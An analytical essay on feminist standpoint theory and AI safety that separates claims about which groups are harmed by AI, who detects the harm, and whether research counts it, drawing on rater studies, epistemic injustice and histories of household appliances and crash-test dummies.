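# Feminist sociology, marginalised groups and the risks of AI: who is harmed, who notices, and whose risks AI safety research counts

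## The question and the terms it uses

Feminist sociology of technology is the study of how gender and power shape what people build, whom they build it for, and who is harmed by it. Writers in this tradition have long argued that people with little power face different harms than designers do, and often notice them earlier. In one chatbot conversation, a tester typed "let's look for the lynching tree", a reference to the mob killings of Black Americans, and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the tester got back. For *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) asked raters in the United States whether this exchange was safe. Black raters called it unsafe much more often than white raters did.

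The Black raters may have seen a harm that the white raters missed, or both groups may have seen the same thing, but it hurts Black readers more. The Black raters may also have had a lower threshold for calling anything unsafe. None of these explanations would show whether the companies and researchers who work on AI take such harms seriously.

### Three claims that can come apart

A marginalised group is a set of people who have systematically less power over institutions and technology because of their gender, race, class, disability, sexuality or nationality. The group need not be small; women are about half of most populations. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined the word "intersectionality" in 1989 for the way disadvantages based on race, gender and other categories combine to produce harms that none of them explains alone.

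Arguments about these groups and technology usually mix three claims. The *exposure claim* is that marginalised groups suffer more or different harm from a technology. The *detection claim* is that they notice or understand some harms sooner or better than other people. The *neglect claim* is that those who study and govern the technology do not count these harms as risks.

Any one of these claims can be true without the others. Suppose a town buys buses whose doors close when a camera detects nobody in the doorway. The camera is too high to detect wheelchair users, so the doors hit them far more often than anyone else. Only the exposure claim is true here, because every passenger can see it happening and the bus company logs each case as a safety incident.

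In another version of the fault, the doors close early whenever the bus stops on a slope, and they hit everyone at the same rate. Wheelchair users, who have learned to watch the doors before they board, are the first to work out that slopes are the cause, and the company acts on their report. Only the detection claim is true in this case. In the last version, the fault is obvious to everyone and hits everyone equally, but the company's accident form has boxes only for passengers on foot. The yearly count therefore leaves out injuries to wheelchair users, and only the neglect claim is true.

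The three often occur together. People whom a machine hurts often have more chances to learn how it hurts them, and a fault that nobody counts can go on hurting the same people for years. But the remedies differ. If the door hurts wheelchair users more than other people, the company should build a better door. If wheelchair users detect faults better, it should hire some of them as testers. If the faults that hurt them go uncounted, it should write a new form for recording faults.

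*Women and the Assessment of Technology* (Bush, 1983), an early feminist essay on the subject, shows how easily the claims merge. Bush calls technology "an equity issue", a matter of who benefits and who suffers. Within about a page she writes that the burden of adjusting to new technology falls more heavily on women, that women in kitchens and laundries know how machines work out in use, and that most men do not know that they lack this knowledge. All of these claims may be right, but her firmest evidence, a finding that American women spent as much time on household tasks in 1966 as in 1926, concerns the burden and provides little evidence about who understood it.

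Her history also shows that exposure is harder to state than it looks, because whether a change counts as a harm can depend on the comparison one makes. When the peoples of the Great Plains acquired horses, women's loads grew lighter, but men owned the horses and gained most of the new wealth and authority. By Bush's account, women ended up better off than before but worse off relative to men.

### Being more worried and being better at detecting

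A group that flags more outputs as harmful than another does not necessarily detect harm better. Psychologists have a standard tool, signal detection theory, to separate how often people flag something from how well they detect it. The theory sorts judgements into four outcomes, which *Mistrust and negative self-esteem*, a study of paranoia, sets out for people judging whether faces look trustworthy. For AI outputs, a hit is a harmful output that the rater flags, and a miss is a harmful output that the rater lets pass. A false alarm is a harmless output that the rater flags, and a correct rejection is a harmless output that the rater lets pass.

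From these outcomes one can calculate two separate things. One is how well the rater tells harmful from harmless, usually written

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28). The other is response bias, the rater's general readiness to say "harmful". Take three invented raters who each judge 100 chatbot replies, 20 of them harmful and 80 harmless.

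| Rater | Harmful replies flagged (of 20) | Harmless replies flagged (of 80) | All flags | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 8 | 18 | 1.28 |
| Beth | 18 | 40 | 58 | 1.28 |
| Carol | 18 | 8 | 26 | 2.56 |

Beth flags replies three times as often as Ann only because she needs less evidence to flag one. She is no better than Ann at telling the two kinds of reply apart. Carol is much better at this than Beth, though she flags fewer than half as many replies.

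A low bar for flagging harm can be reasonable. *Mistrust and negative self-esteem* notes that response bias shifts with the consequences of each kind of error, and a person for whom a miss does more harm has reason to accept more false alarms. So a group that suffers more from some harm has good reason to flag it readily, even if the group is no better than anyone else at detecting it. Greater concern among marginalised groups is therefore weak evidence for the detection claim, because we would expect to see it even if only the exposure claim were true.

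The threshold for reporting a problem can also be too high. *Learning to detect sexism*, an evaluation of a short training video, uses the same theory to separate accuracy in detecting sexism from readiness to report it. It cites evidence that people who believe more strongly in meritocracy are less likely to perceive prejudice. Neither a calm group nor a worried one is a neutral baseline. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) similarly describes each paid worker who labels data for AI by a true-positive rate and a false-positive rate. Both rates are needed because a group can do better on one and worse on the other.

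Signal detection theory is hard to apply here because it needs a known correct answer. A biopsy can supply one for a medical scan, but nothing comparable exists for the lynching-tree reply, and Homan and colleagues treat perceptions of safety as intrinsically subjective. If the harm is the reply's effect on its reader, then the Black raters are reporting an injury that falls mainly on people like them, which supports the exposure claim. If the harm instead lies in something anyone could recognise in principle, such as the chatbot treating a racist murder as an outing, then a rater can miss it, and it makes sense to ask who detects it better.

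Researchers sometimes treat an expert's verdict as the correct answer, but experts have a social position too. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), a study of people judging AI-generated images, had demographic data on its raters but not on its experts, so it could not check whether the experts' backgrounds affected their answers. The detection claim is easiest to test on harms that leave evidence independent of anyone's opinion, such as a wrong diagnosis or a false arrest.

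### Where the argument comes from

The argument is older than the AI industry. In *Gender and Technology*, Balka, Wagner and colleagues (2024) trace feminist writing on science and technology to the 1960s and 1970s, when women scientists led the criticism, and say the gendering of technology became a research topic in the 1980s. In *Feminist theories of technology* (2010), the sociologist Judy Wajcman describes starting from the Marxist labour process debates of the 1970s, which were about how conflict between employers and workers shapes the machines in a workplace. Socialist feminists added that the division of labour was also a sexual hierarchy.

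Cynthia Cockburn's fieldwork on the arrival of computerised typesetting in the printing industry, which Balka and colleagues summarise, shows what this meant in practice. The technology threatened the compositors, mostly men, whose craft depended on working with hot metal. They had kept unskilled workers out of the composing room, but now they allied with those workers' union to keep women out.

Wajcman describes technology as both a source and a consequence of gender relations. Designers make assumptions about who will use a technology and how, and its use then strengthens or weakens the gender relations that shaped it. On this view, bringing more women into design matters beyond equal opportunity in hiring, because design determines how the world "is shaped, and for whom".

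Wajcman recounts the field's pessimistic phase in the 1980s and its enthusiastic phase in the 1990s, when some writers expected the internet to free people from gender altogether. She accepts neither view, and the field does not hold that technology always harms women. By the late 1980s Black feminists and others had objected to treating women as a single group, so later researchers consider race, class, disability and sexuality alongside gender. The detection claim comes from standpoint theory, a part of this literature which holds that inquiry should start from the lives of people whom science has excluded.

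### AI safety and AI ethics

"AI safety" has a narrow sense and a broad one. In the narrow sense, it is research on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend), loss of control, dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons, and catastrophic misuse of highly capable AI. In the broad sense, it is the prevention of any serious harm from AI, including discrimination, abuse and faults in deployed systems. AI ethics is research on the harms AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, surveillance and unaccountable decisions.

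Most of AI ethics therefore falls within AI safety in the broad sense but outside it in the narrow sense. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broad sense in *What Is AI Safety?*, but they still exclude work that is mainly about something other than harm, such as who may legitimately hold power or what justice requires for people whom a system has already injured.

Both the broad and narrow senses of "safety" are in use. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) observes that influential documents such as the *International AI Safety Report* often extend "safety" to cover the full range of risks from advanced AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that many researchers would accept the broad definition if asked, but speak and act on the narrow one. They describe this using a distinction from feminist philosophy between the *manifest* concept, which people think they are using,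 and the *operative* concept, which determines how they apply the word.

AI safety and AI ethics are different research traditions. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to philosophers who worried about superintelligent machines, and AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. When a system fails, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to look for a historical inequality that the system has absorbed. In the co-author network that Roytburg and Miller mapped, more than four in five collaborations stayed within one tradition.

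The neglect claim depends largely on how "AI safety" is defined. If the term means the narrow field, most discrimination falls outside it by definition. A critic must then argue that the field draws money and attention away from other work, or that it has taken over the word "safety" and the influence that comes with it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the second kind of argument, because the boundary of a field affects which projects its members pursue and which experts policymakers consult. If "AI safety" has the broad sense, the absence of discrimination from safety research would be an omission, which can be checked by counting how much of that research addresses discrimination.

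Three studies that count safety and ethics papers draw the boundary between the two differently, so their totals will differ even if none of them makes a mistake. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, use the narrow definition to sort conference papers. They concede that this makes the finding that research on race counts as ethics "partly true by construction", so they add measures that do not depend on the sorting, such as the vocabulary each abstract uses for the harm it studies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, take their ethics papers from two conferences and their safety papers from an earlier review and the output of selected laboratories and researchers. Roytburg and Miller use keywords and a language model.

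A harm is damage to someone, while a risk is a possible harm that somebody has decided to estimate and manage. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, points out that a regulator must first decide who or what is at risk and how much risk is tolerable. Fry argues that these judgements repeat dominant views about whose interests matter most and so exclude marginalised groups. The first point is hard to dispute, but the second needs checking case by case. Fry's main example, the European Union's AI Act, supports it only in part, because the Act lists risks to fundamental rights and bans systems that cause significant harm by exploiting people's age, disability or economic circumstances.

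### What each kind of evidence can test

Histories of earlier technologies can show who was harmed and who raised the alarm first, so they are evidence about exposure and, to a degree, about detection. But people remember the warnings that came true, and a history that leaves out false alarms can't be used to estimate even a rough d′, the measure of how well someone distinguishes real risks from false ones.

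Surveys can measure concern and collect reports of harm that people have experienced. They can show, for example, that women rate a hazard as more serious than men do, but not whose estimate is closer to the truth. Rating experiments improve on this by having everyone judge the same outputs, though they test detection only where an independent answer key exists. Their ratings can also mislead. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* found that some groups used the ends of the harm scale more and others the middle. Answers also changed a good deal when raters judged harm to other people instead of harm to themselves.

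Algorithm audits are systematic tests of whether a system treats people wrongly or unequally. They give the most direct evidence on exposure because they compare outcomes between groups. Knowing who first suspected the fault, and why, can then provide some evidence on detection. Like the histories, though, a collection of successful audits omits suspicions that were never confirmed, because nobody publishes a list of them.

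Sexual deepfakes, fabricated sexual images of real people, are a harm that can be followed over several years to ask all three questions: whom it harmed, who warned about it, and how long companies and legislators took to respond. They are only one harm, though, and a case chosen because the warnings proved right cannot show how often such warnings are right.

Counts of what papers, company policies and laws cover test only the neglect claim. They can miss things. Silva and Oduro, for example, read only titles and abstracts. Counts also can't settle whether a harm receives too small a share of attention, because that depends on how much the harm matters compared with others.

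## Why social position might affect what people know about harm

Standpoint theory began with Marx's argument about work. He thought that owners and workers see the economy differently because they spend their days doing different things, and that only the workers' position makes a correct view possible. In the 1970s several feminist scholars asked, largely independently, whether something similar holds for women and men. The detection claim comes from their answers. These scholars agree that people's place in society affects what they can find out, but they give different reasons, which lead to different expectations about who will notice problems with an AI system.

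### From housework to knowledge

The political theorist Nancy Hartsock (1983) gave the argument its classic form in a chapter called *The Feminist Standpoint*. She starts from Marx's account of wages. In the labour market, worker and employer look like two free people making a fair exchange. Inside the factory, the employer keeps part of the value that the worker produces, which someone who looked only at the market would not see. Hartsock then follows the worker home, where he is the one who strides ahead, while his wife, whom Marx had left out of his account, comes behind with the groceries and the baby.

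Hartsock argues that what people do all day limits what they can understand about society. If two groups lead opposite kinds of life and one rules the other, the rulers' picture of society will be "partial and perverse". Yet nobody can dismiss that picture as simply false, because the rulers have the power to make everyone live by it. The worker, for example, really does have to sell his labour. The oppressed therefore have to work out a better picture through analysis and through political struggle, in which they learn how the arrangement operates. Hartsock calls the result a standpoint, and she expects it to reveal existing relations as inhuman and to point beyond them. She writes of a "feminist" standpoint instead of a "female" one because women have to achieve it.

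The weakest part of her case is a psychoanalytic theory in which boys form their identity by separating from their mothers and girls by staying connected to them. Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, recalls a 1986 objection that the traits this theory attributes to women closely resemble those that advocates of a pan-African world view attribute to both African men and African women. If so, the way mothers raise girls can't explain these traits. The argument from the division of labour doesn't depend on the psychoanalytic theory.

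The sociologist Dorothy Smith made a similar argument about her own discipline. She argued that women cared for bodies and the places where they live, which freed men in ruling groups to spend their time on abstractions. The better women did this work, the less those men saw it as work, and the sociologists among them wrote little about it. Smith proposed starting from women's everyday situation and asking what produced it. Munro quotes her term "bifurcated consciousness", which describes living in both the world of practical care and the world of abstractions. Smith had in mind people like nurses and secretaries, who fit particular people into an institution's categories. They are well placed to see where the categories fail, as a clerk at a bus company would be if its accident form had no box for wheelchair users.

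*Learning from the Outsider Within* (Collins, 1986) puts more weight on access. In 1940 almost 60 per cent of employed Black women in the United States were domestic workers. They cooked, cleaned and raised children in white households to which they knew they could never belong, and they saw at close range that their employers owed their status largely to racism rather than talent. The researcher Judith Rollins, who took domestic jobs for six months, was once eating lunch in the kitchen while her employers talked as if she weren't there. She wrote notes on a pad for ten minutes, and they showed no sign of noticing. Collins calls this position the "outsider within". People in it are near enough to see what happens and distant enough to notice patterns that insiders take for granted. A group that a powerful institution shuts out completely would therefore have the distance but lack the information.

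### Strong objectivity and situated knowledge

The philosopher Sandra Harding (a different Harding from the co-author of *What Is AI Safety?*) has an argument that needs neither Marx nor psychoanalysis. Scientists remove personal bias by repeating one another's work. If one laboratory's values have crept into its results, a laboratory with different values will get different results, and somebody will notice. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, points out that this fails for any assumption that all the laboratories share. In statistical terms, suppose that each observer's report is

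report = truth + shared bias + personal error.

Averaging more reports shrinks observers' personal errors towards zero but does not reduce a bias they all share. Harding's remedy, which she calls *strong objectivity*, is to study the researchers as critically as they study their subject, and to start research from the lives of people the research community has excluded.

An outsider with a different bias will disagree with everyone else, which shows that someone is wrong but not who. Harding accepts this, and argues that marginalised lives supply research problems rather than solutions, and that anyone can start research from them. She notes that Hegel argued that the slave's activities give the better view of slavery, though he was not a slave himself.

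Donna Haraway, a biologist turned historian of science, introduced the phrase "situated knowledges" in the 1980s. She argued that people always see from a particular body and place, and she called the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere the "God trick". She also rejected the idea that all views are equally good, and Harding quotes her demand for "faithful accounts of a 'real' world". Haraway was warier than Hartsock of treating any group's view as the deeper one. She thought the view from below was often better but still needed criticism.

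The sharpest disagreement is over who can take up a standpoint. Collins wrote that Black women's shared experience gives them an angle of vision that others do not have. Harding holds that, with a great deal of work, men can produce feminist knowledge and white people can learn to think from Black lives. If Collins is right, an AI company can get this knowledge only from people who share that experience, whereas on Harding's view its existing staff could learn some of it.

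### Why "women" is often the wrong group

Hartsock set aside differences of race and class among women, but reluctantly, because she saw that this might make lesbians and women of colour invisible. One case in Crenshaw's work on intersectionality illustrates the danger. Five Black women sued General Motors, which had hired no Black women before 1964 and later laid off its newest workers first. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had long employed white women in its offices, and it sent the race claim to join another lawsuit. Neither comparing women with men nor comparing Black workers with white workers could show what had happened to Black women.

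An average over all women can hide both a harm to some of them and what those women know about it. Susan Brownmiller, a white feminist, argued in 1975 that rape was a means of political control. This was an insight, but she also repeated the myth that Black men are especially prone to rape. Angela Davis pointed out that the myth harms Black women too, because it goes with an image of them as promiscuous, which makes people less likely to believe them when they report an assault.

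### The theory in its modern form

Philosophers now usually split standpoint theory into separate theses, and theorists differ on which they accept. Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, lists three, and Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, adds a fourth about method. An example Milanovich takes from the philosopher Briana Toole helps distinguish them. Elsabeth, who uses a wheelchair, and Janie, who does not, attend classes on the upper floors of a college tower in Manhattan. Elsabeth has to wait for the lift, and then for someone to open a door that has no automatic button. When the college sends out an accessibility survey, Elsabeth lists what needs fixing, while Janie answers that things seem fine to her.

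| Thesis | What it asserts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Situated knowledge | Social position shapes what people know | The two students know different things about the same building |
| Inversion | On some questions, people with less power know more | Elsabeth can name the barriers and Janie can't |
| Achievement | A standpoint takes work and does not come with the position | Elsabeth may not yet have an account of why colleges build this way, or whom else it keeps out |
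| Methodological imperative | Some research should start from marginalised lives | The college should begin its review with Elsabeth's route to class |

Milanovich thinks Elsabeth has an advantage but no standpoint. She learned about the doors by going through them. To have a standpoint, she would also need to analyse how she came to know what she knows and why others ignore it. She might discover, for instance, that many transgender people share her need for a safe and accessible bathroom.

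An experiment that recruits people by race and gender, as Homan and colleagues did for their chatbot ratings, tests whether a social position gives people an advantage, but it can't test what they would see after months of working on a problem together.

### Must a standpoint be achieved?

Liam Kofi Bright, a philosopher who draws on W. E. B. Du Bois, argued in 2024 that standpoint theory would be better off without the achievement thesis. He worries that theorists use it to decide what marginalised people think before asking them. Milanovich quotes him as saying that to achieve a standpoint is "to come to agree with what people with humanities ...". Collins's position is open to this complaint because she allowed that Black women's standpoint might not be clear to Black women themselves and gave Black intellectuals the job of clarifying it. Bright proposes that a group's standpoint is whatever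 would win a majority vote among its members.

He supports this with the Condorcet jury theorem. If each of n voters independently has a chance p of being right on a yes-or-no question, and n is odd, the chance that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n. When p is 0.6, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 voters about 98% of the time. So a group whose members have only a slight edge as individuals can have a large one together.

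The same formula supports Milanovich's objection. When each voter has a 0.4 chance of being right, the majority of 101 voters is right about 2% of the time. Marginalised people take in misinformation, nationalism and contempt for their own group like everyone else. On questions where this has happened, a vote makes matters worse. They may also all have heard the same falsehood from the same source, so their votes would not be independent. Bright's representative would have to present the majority's view even if it was wrong.

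Whether p is above one half surely depends on the question. Wheelchair users are very likely to be right about whether a door stops them. They have less of an advantage in judging why the college installed it, or whether another group's complaint is justified. Bright's method suits the first kind of question better than the others, and most reports of harm from AI begin with a question of that kind.

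Milanovich responds to the charge of dogmatism by arguing that a standpoint is always open to revision, and that one which doesn't fit the group's experience has failed as an account of the facts. This is fair in principle, but there is still no agreed method for telling who has achieved a standpoint. Tilton admits that this is difficult to judge for anyone, marginalised or not. A researcher testing the thesis would need an observable substitute, such as years in a campaigning organisation or hours of training.

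### What can people in dominant groups know?

Tilton disputes an argument that some readers of standpoint theory use to conclude that men cannot understand sexism or that white people cannot understand racism. As she reconstructs it, the argument is that only marginalised people can achieve the relevant standpoint, and that people without it face severe limits on what they can know about that form of oppression, so people in dominant groups face those limits. She rejects the first premise. In 1972, three years before Brownmiller's book, the historian Gerda Lerner, who was also white, attacked the myth of the Black rapist and described what it did to Black women. Brownmiller's race had something to do with her mistake but did not make it inevitable.

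Tilton also thinks the belief does political damage, because it gives people in dominant groups an excuse for not finding out what they supposedly cannot know. Lerner's case is a counterexample, which is enough to refute "cannot", but it does not show how often white writers managed what she did.

Tilton proposes three mechanisms to explain why marginalisation makes a difference to what people know. Marginalised people have more evidence, since others enforce demeaning roles on them directly. They notice when stereotypes about them conflict with what they know of themselves. They also have an incentive to find out how the social arrangement works, because it harms them. None of these mechanisms guarantees knowledge, and an outsider who listens carefully can benefit from all of them. The mechanisms are also much easier to test than a claim about how a whole group sees the world.

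### Objections

Critics have long accused standpoint theory of essentialism, the assumption that all women think alike because they are women. Wylie doubts that any standpoint theorist ever held this view, and reports that everyone in the debate now rejects both it and the idea that oppressed people automatically know better. Rejecting these ideas may have left the theory with less justification. *The self undermining of feminist standpoint theory* (2025), a post on the philosophy blog Love of All Wisdom, argues that Hartsock's theory had a justification as long as it rested on material life, but that later versions lost this basis and put little in its place.

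Milanovich's examples suggest a reply. People who work nights in Seattle and Kansas City learn much the same things about their cities, because few coffee shops in either are open at midnight. They don't need to share an essence to learn the same things. Explaining shared knowledge this way makes the theory more plausible but also more ordinary. If experience of any kind brings knowledge, marginalised people know about marginalisation much as mechanics know about cars. Tilton thinks this leaves out what is special about marginalisation, but it may be enough to support the detection claim. For example, someone who is rejected by a face-recognition gate every morning will know more about that gate than a colleague who walks straight through.

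A deeper problem is the bias paradox. If every view is partial, nobody seems to have grounds to prefer one to another. Harding answers that people can hold different beliefs for social reasons without those beliefs being equally true. She compares sexist and feminist accounts of women to the claims that the earth is flat and that it is round. Her answer shows that standpoint theorists are not relativists, but it doesn't show why starting from the lives of marginalised people should bring anyone closer to the truth.

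Wylie proposes a better approach. She would judge claims by familiar standards such as fit with the evidence, consistency and explanatory power, and treat a person's position as one piece of information about how reliable that person is likely to be on a given question. Astronomers treat telescopes in the same way, trusting them at some wavelengths and correcting for their known faults at others. The drawback is that nobody can declare in advance that the view from below is better, because that has to be established for each question.

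Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, a philosopher at Georgetown University, accepts much of this but objects to how people apply it. In meetings, people who want to respect marginalised knowledge often defer to whichever member of a marginalised group is present. But that person has usually had more education, money or luck than most of the group. Milanovich quotes his remark that we may learn more from "the rooms we don't enter" than from anything people say in the meeting, and replies that standpoint theorists have been saying nearly the same thing. That seems right, and it makes the warning more useful. Putting one disabled engineer on an advisory panel is a poor substitute for asking many disabled people what happened when they used the product.

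Oppression can also hide harm from the people it hurts. Milanovich recounts the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's example of a woman in rural India who has a violent partner and comes to believe, from talking to people around her, that such violence is normal. Standpoint theorists answer that this is why people must achieve a standpoint. A reviewer pointed out to Milanovich that whoever recognises the woman's belief as distorted might have distorted beliefs too. Milanovich responds that recognising oppression is a social activity and that no undistorted position exists.

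This can make the theory hard to test. A theorist could count every marginalised person who reports a harm as evidence for the theory and explain away those who don't as victims of ideology. Researchers can avoid this by stating beforehand which people should be better at recognising which harms.

### How people ignore an accurate report

Even a group that is good at detecting a harm may fail to get anyone to act on it. Miranda Fricker's book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes two ways this can happen. In *testimonial injustice*, prejudice leads a hearer to believe someone less than they should. Fricker's example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury will not believe a Black defendant. In *hermeneutical injustice*, people lack the shared concepts to make sense of what happens to them. Carmita Wood, for example, left her job at Cornell University because a professor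 kept molesting her, and officials refused her claim for unemployment benefit because she had no accepted way to describe why she had left. Women who met to discuss her case and their own experiences then coined the term "sexual harassment".

A small calculation shows how testimonial injustice works. Suppose that one in ten products has a fault, and that a customer would complain about 80% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. Her complaint should raise a manager's estimate of the chance that a product is faulty from 10% to 47%. If the manager wrongly assumes that people like her complain about 40% of sound products, the estimate rises only to 18%. If the company investigates only when the estimate is above one in three, this mistake would stop it from investigating her complaint.

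Discounting her report is unjust only if the manager is wrong about her. If she complained as readily as Beth, the rater described earlier who flagged half of all harmless replies, an estimate of about 17% would be correct. So an ignored report is not in itself evidence of prejudice. We also have to know how accurate the reporter is.

Hermeneutical injustice can occur earlier than testimonial injustice, because victims may not be able to say what is wrong. Even once they find the words, others may refuse to learn them. Tilton cites the philosophers Gaile Pohlhaus and Charles Mills, who describe this kind of ignorance as something dominant groups actively maintain because it benefits them. In terms of the three claims, hermeneutical injustice can prevent people from detecting a harm, while testimonial injustice can lead others to neglect a harm that people have already detected.

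### Carrying the theory over to AI

Lauren Klein and Catherine D'Ignazio apply this tradition to AI in *Data Feminism for AI* (2024). The paper restates the seven principles for data science from their earlier book, *Data Feminism*, which include examining power, considering context and making labour visible. It also suggests two more, on environmental impact and consent. The principle closest to standpoint theory is to embrace pluralism, which means combining many perspectives and giving priority to local and experiential knowledge. Klein and D'Ignazio expect the principles to help researchers identify harms before a system is released. This is a version of the detection claim, which a set of principles can't establish. Most of the other principles, such as asking for consent, would be worth following even if marginalised groups were no better than anyone else at spotting faults.

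Sina Fazelpour and Will Fleisher make a more modest argument in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025). They warn of "perspectival homogenization", in which developers suppress disagreement without good reason. This can happen when developers label training data by majority vote, a common method. If seven of ten raters call a reply harmless and three call it harmful, the developer records only "harmless". If those three were the only raters who understood an insult in the reply, the recorded label is wrong.

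Disagreement between groups can be useful even when no group is better than another at finding faults. Suppose two testers each miss 40% of a system's faults. If they miss the same faults, the second tester adds nothing. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 16%, though the developer will also have more false alarms to check. A mixed team that finds more faults is therefore weak evidence for standpoint theory, because two equally good testers with different blind spots would also find more.

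### Five predictions

Tilton doesn't say where marginalisation brings an advantage, because she agrees with Wylie that this is an empirical question. The predictions below follow from the mechanisms above, and each could turn out to be wrong.

1. **The advantage should appear only for harms tied to the group's own situation.** Black women should do better at recognising abuse that targets Black women, and no better at judging, say, whether a chatbot's chemistry advice is dangerous. Researchers would have to say which harms count as tied to the group before collecting the data. An equal advantage on unrelated harms would count against the prediction, because it would point to general caution or skill. So would no advantage on the group's own harms.

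2. **The group should be more accurate as well as quicker to object.** Where an independent answer exists, its members should have a higher d′, the measure of how well someone tells harmful from harmless. The prediction fails if they catch more real harms only by raising more false alarms, with a d′ no higher than anyone else's.

3. **Experience and study should matter more than identity alone.** Within a marginalised group, people who have met the harm or worked on it with others should do better than people who haven't, and outsiders who study it should close part of the gap. If neither experience nor training made any difference, the achievement thesis would be in trouble. If outsiders never improved, Tilton would be wrong about what dominant groups can learn.

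4. **Affected people should often notice first.** When an AI system has a fault that falls mainly on one group, members of that group should be the first to report it more often than they are for faults that fall on everyone alike. The prediction fails if developers' routine tests usually find such faults before the people they affect.

5. **Accurate reports from marginalised groups should get a slower response.** Companies and officials should take longer to act on them than on reports of equally serious harm, with equally good evidence, from people with more status. Equal response times for matched reports would count against Fricker's mechanism, even if marginalised groups turned out to be excellent at detecting harm.

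## What happened with earlier technologies

The prediction that affected people often notice a fault first is easiest to check with older technologies, because researchers have had decades to work out who was right. Feminist writers often cite household appliances and crash-test dummies. In the Woburn leukaemia cluster and the dispute over silicone breast implants, ordinary people accused companies of making them ill, and researchers later reached very different conclusions about the two accusations.

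### Household appliances

Manufacturers sold electric appliances as labour-saving machines. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that the appliances had removed drudgery without giving housewives more free time. *Less Work For Mother?*, an article in *Invention & Technology* magazine, summarises the evidence. Time studies in the first three decades of the twentieth century found that the average American housewife did 50 to 60 hours of unpaid work a week. Half a century later, she still worked those hours despite having a house full of motorised appliances.

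The weekly time spent on laundry barely changed as electric washers spread, going from 5.8 hours in 1925 to 6.2 in 1964. Before the electric washer, many families paid a laundress or sent the washing out. The machine put most of these services out of business and moved the work into the home. People also began to expect cleaner clothes and sheets, and by the 1980s a housewife washed about ten times as much, by weight, as her mother had. The car had a similar effect on shopping. Grocers, bakers and doctors stopped coming to the door once women could drive to them. By the 1970s women spent about a full working day each week on the road and in shops, up from less than two hours in the 1920s.

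The effects of household appliances differed by class. The vacuum cleaner arrived as the number of servants was falling, so well-off women began doing work their maids used to do. General Electric advertised in 1918 that its machine, unlike a maid, would not quit, get drunk or demand higher wages. Poorer women, who had never had maids, could keep a larger home, and keep it cleaner, in the same number of hours, while laundresses lost their trade.

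A later study, Ramey's *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009), linked old time diaries to modern surveys and covered women in general, whereas Cowan's main figures describe housewives. Women aged 18 to 64 spent 18 fewer hours a week on home production in 2005 than in 1900, and men spent about 13 more, according to NBER's summary of Ramey's results, *Hours Spent in Homemaking Have Changed Little This Century* (2008). But women's hours had fallen by only about six by 1965, so Cowan's puzzle remains for the decades when most of the machines arrived.

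Some of the later fall came from women taking jobs. Cowan put housework at 35 hours a week for women who also worked full-time. If other women do 55 hours, and the employed share rises from a quarter to a half, the average drops from 50 hours to 45 even if appliances save no time. Appliances probably did eventually save some time. Married couples' housework fell from 33.3 hours a week in 1983 to 23.2 in 2015. In the University of Michigan Institute for Social Research's *The kids are all right*, one of the researchers attributes part of the fall to dishwashers and prepared food.

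Housewives knew they were tired, but they could not see that their grandmothers had worked the same hours. Discovering this required time diaries from several decades and scholars who thought housework worth studying, and few scholars did before the 1970s. The case supports the exposure claim, with the qualification about class, and Dorothy Smith's complaint that sociologists overlooked this kind of work. It offers little evidence that the people affected detected the pattern first.

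### Crash-test dummies

Since the 1970s, US regulators have used dummies to measure how well cars protect people. Engineers first designed a dummy of a midsize man, then scaled it to make a large man and a small woman. *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026), a report to Congress from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, gives this history. The small woman is at the "5th percentile", meaning that only one woman in twenty is smaller. According to NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices; THOR 50th Percentile Adult Male Test Dummy* (2023), the reason for using an average man and a small woman is that a car that protects both should protect the people in between. Federal tests use no dummy of an average woman.

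The bookend argument works only if size is the main difference between women's and men's bodies in a crash. The small female dummy can't test this assumption, because its designers relied mainly on scaled male data, as NHTSA's *THOR 5TH Overview* concedes.

Women fare worse than men in car crashes, but the gap in deaths has shrunk. NHTSA estimated that women in the front seats were 18.3% more likely than men to die in physically similar crashes in vehicles from model years 1960 to 2009. The figure was 6.3% for model years 2010 to 2020 and 2.9% for 2015 to 2020. The agency attributes much of the decline to better seat belts and air bags. So most of the known gap in deaths closed before regulators adopted a more realistic female dummy. Such a dummy could still be useful, since it might have closed the gap sooner and the gap in injuries remains.

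For injuries, NHTSA ran 150 statistical models covering different body parts and types of crash. Women fared significantly worse in 39 of them (26%). If there were no real differences, chance would produce about four such results. In frontal crashes, women's odds of a moderate or worse injury were 46% higher than men's, and their odds of a foot or ankle injury were 128% higher. In its press release, the agency describes these as differences in "risk", which slightly overstates them. If 10% of men in some type of crash suffer an injury, 46% higher odds means that 14% of women do, a 40% higher risk. For most serious injuries, such as those to the head and chest, NHTSA found no significant difference.

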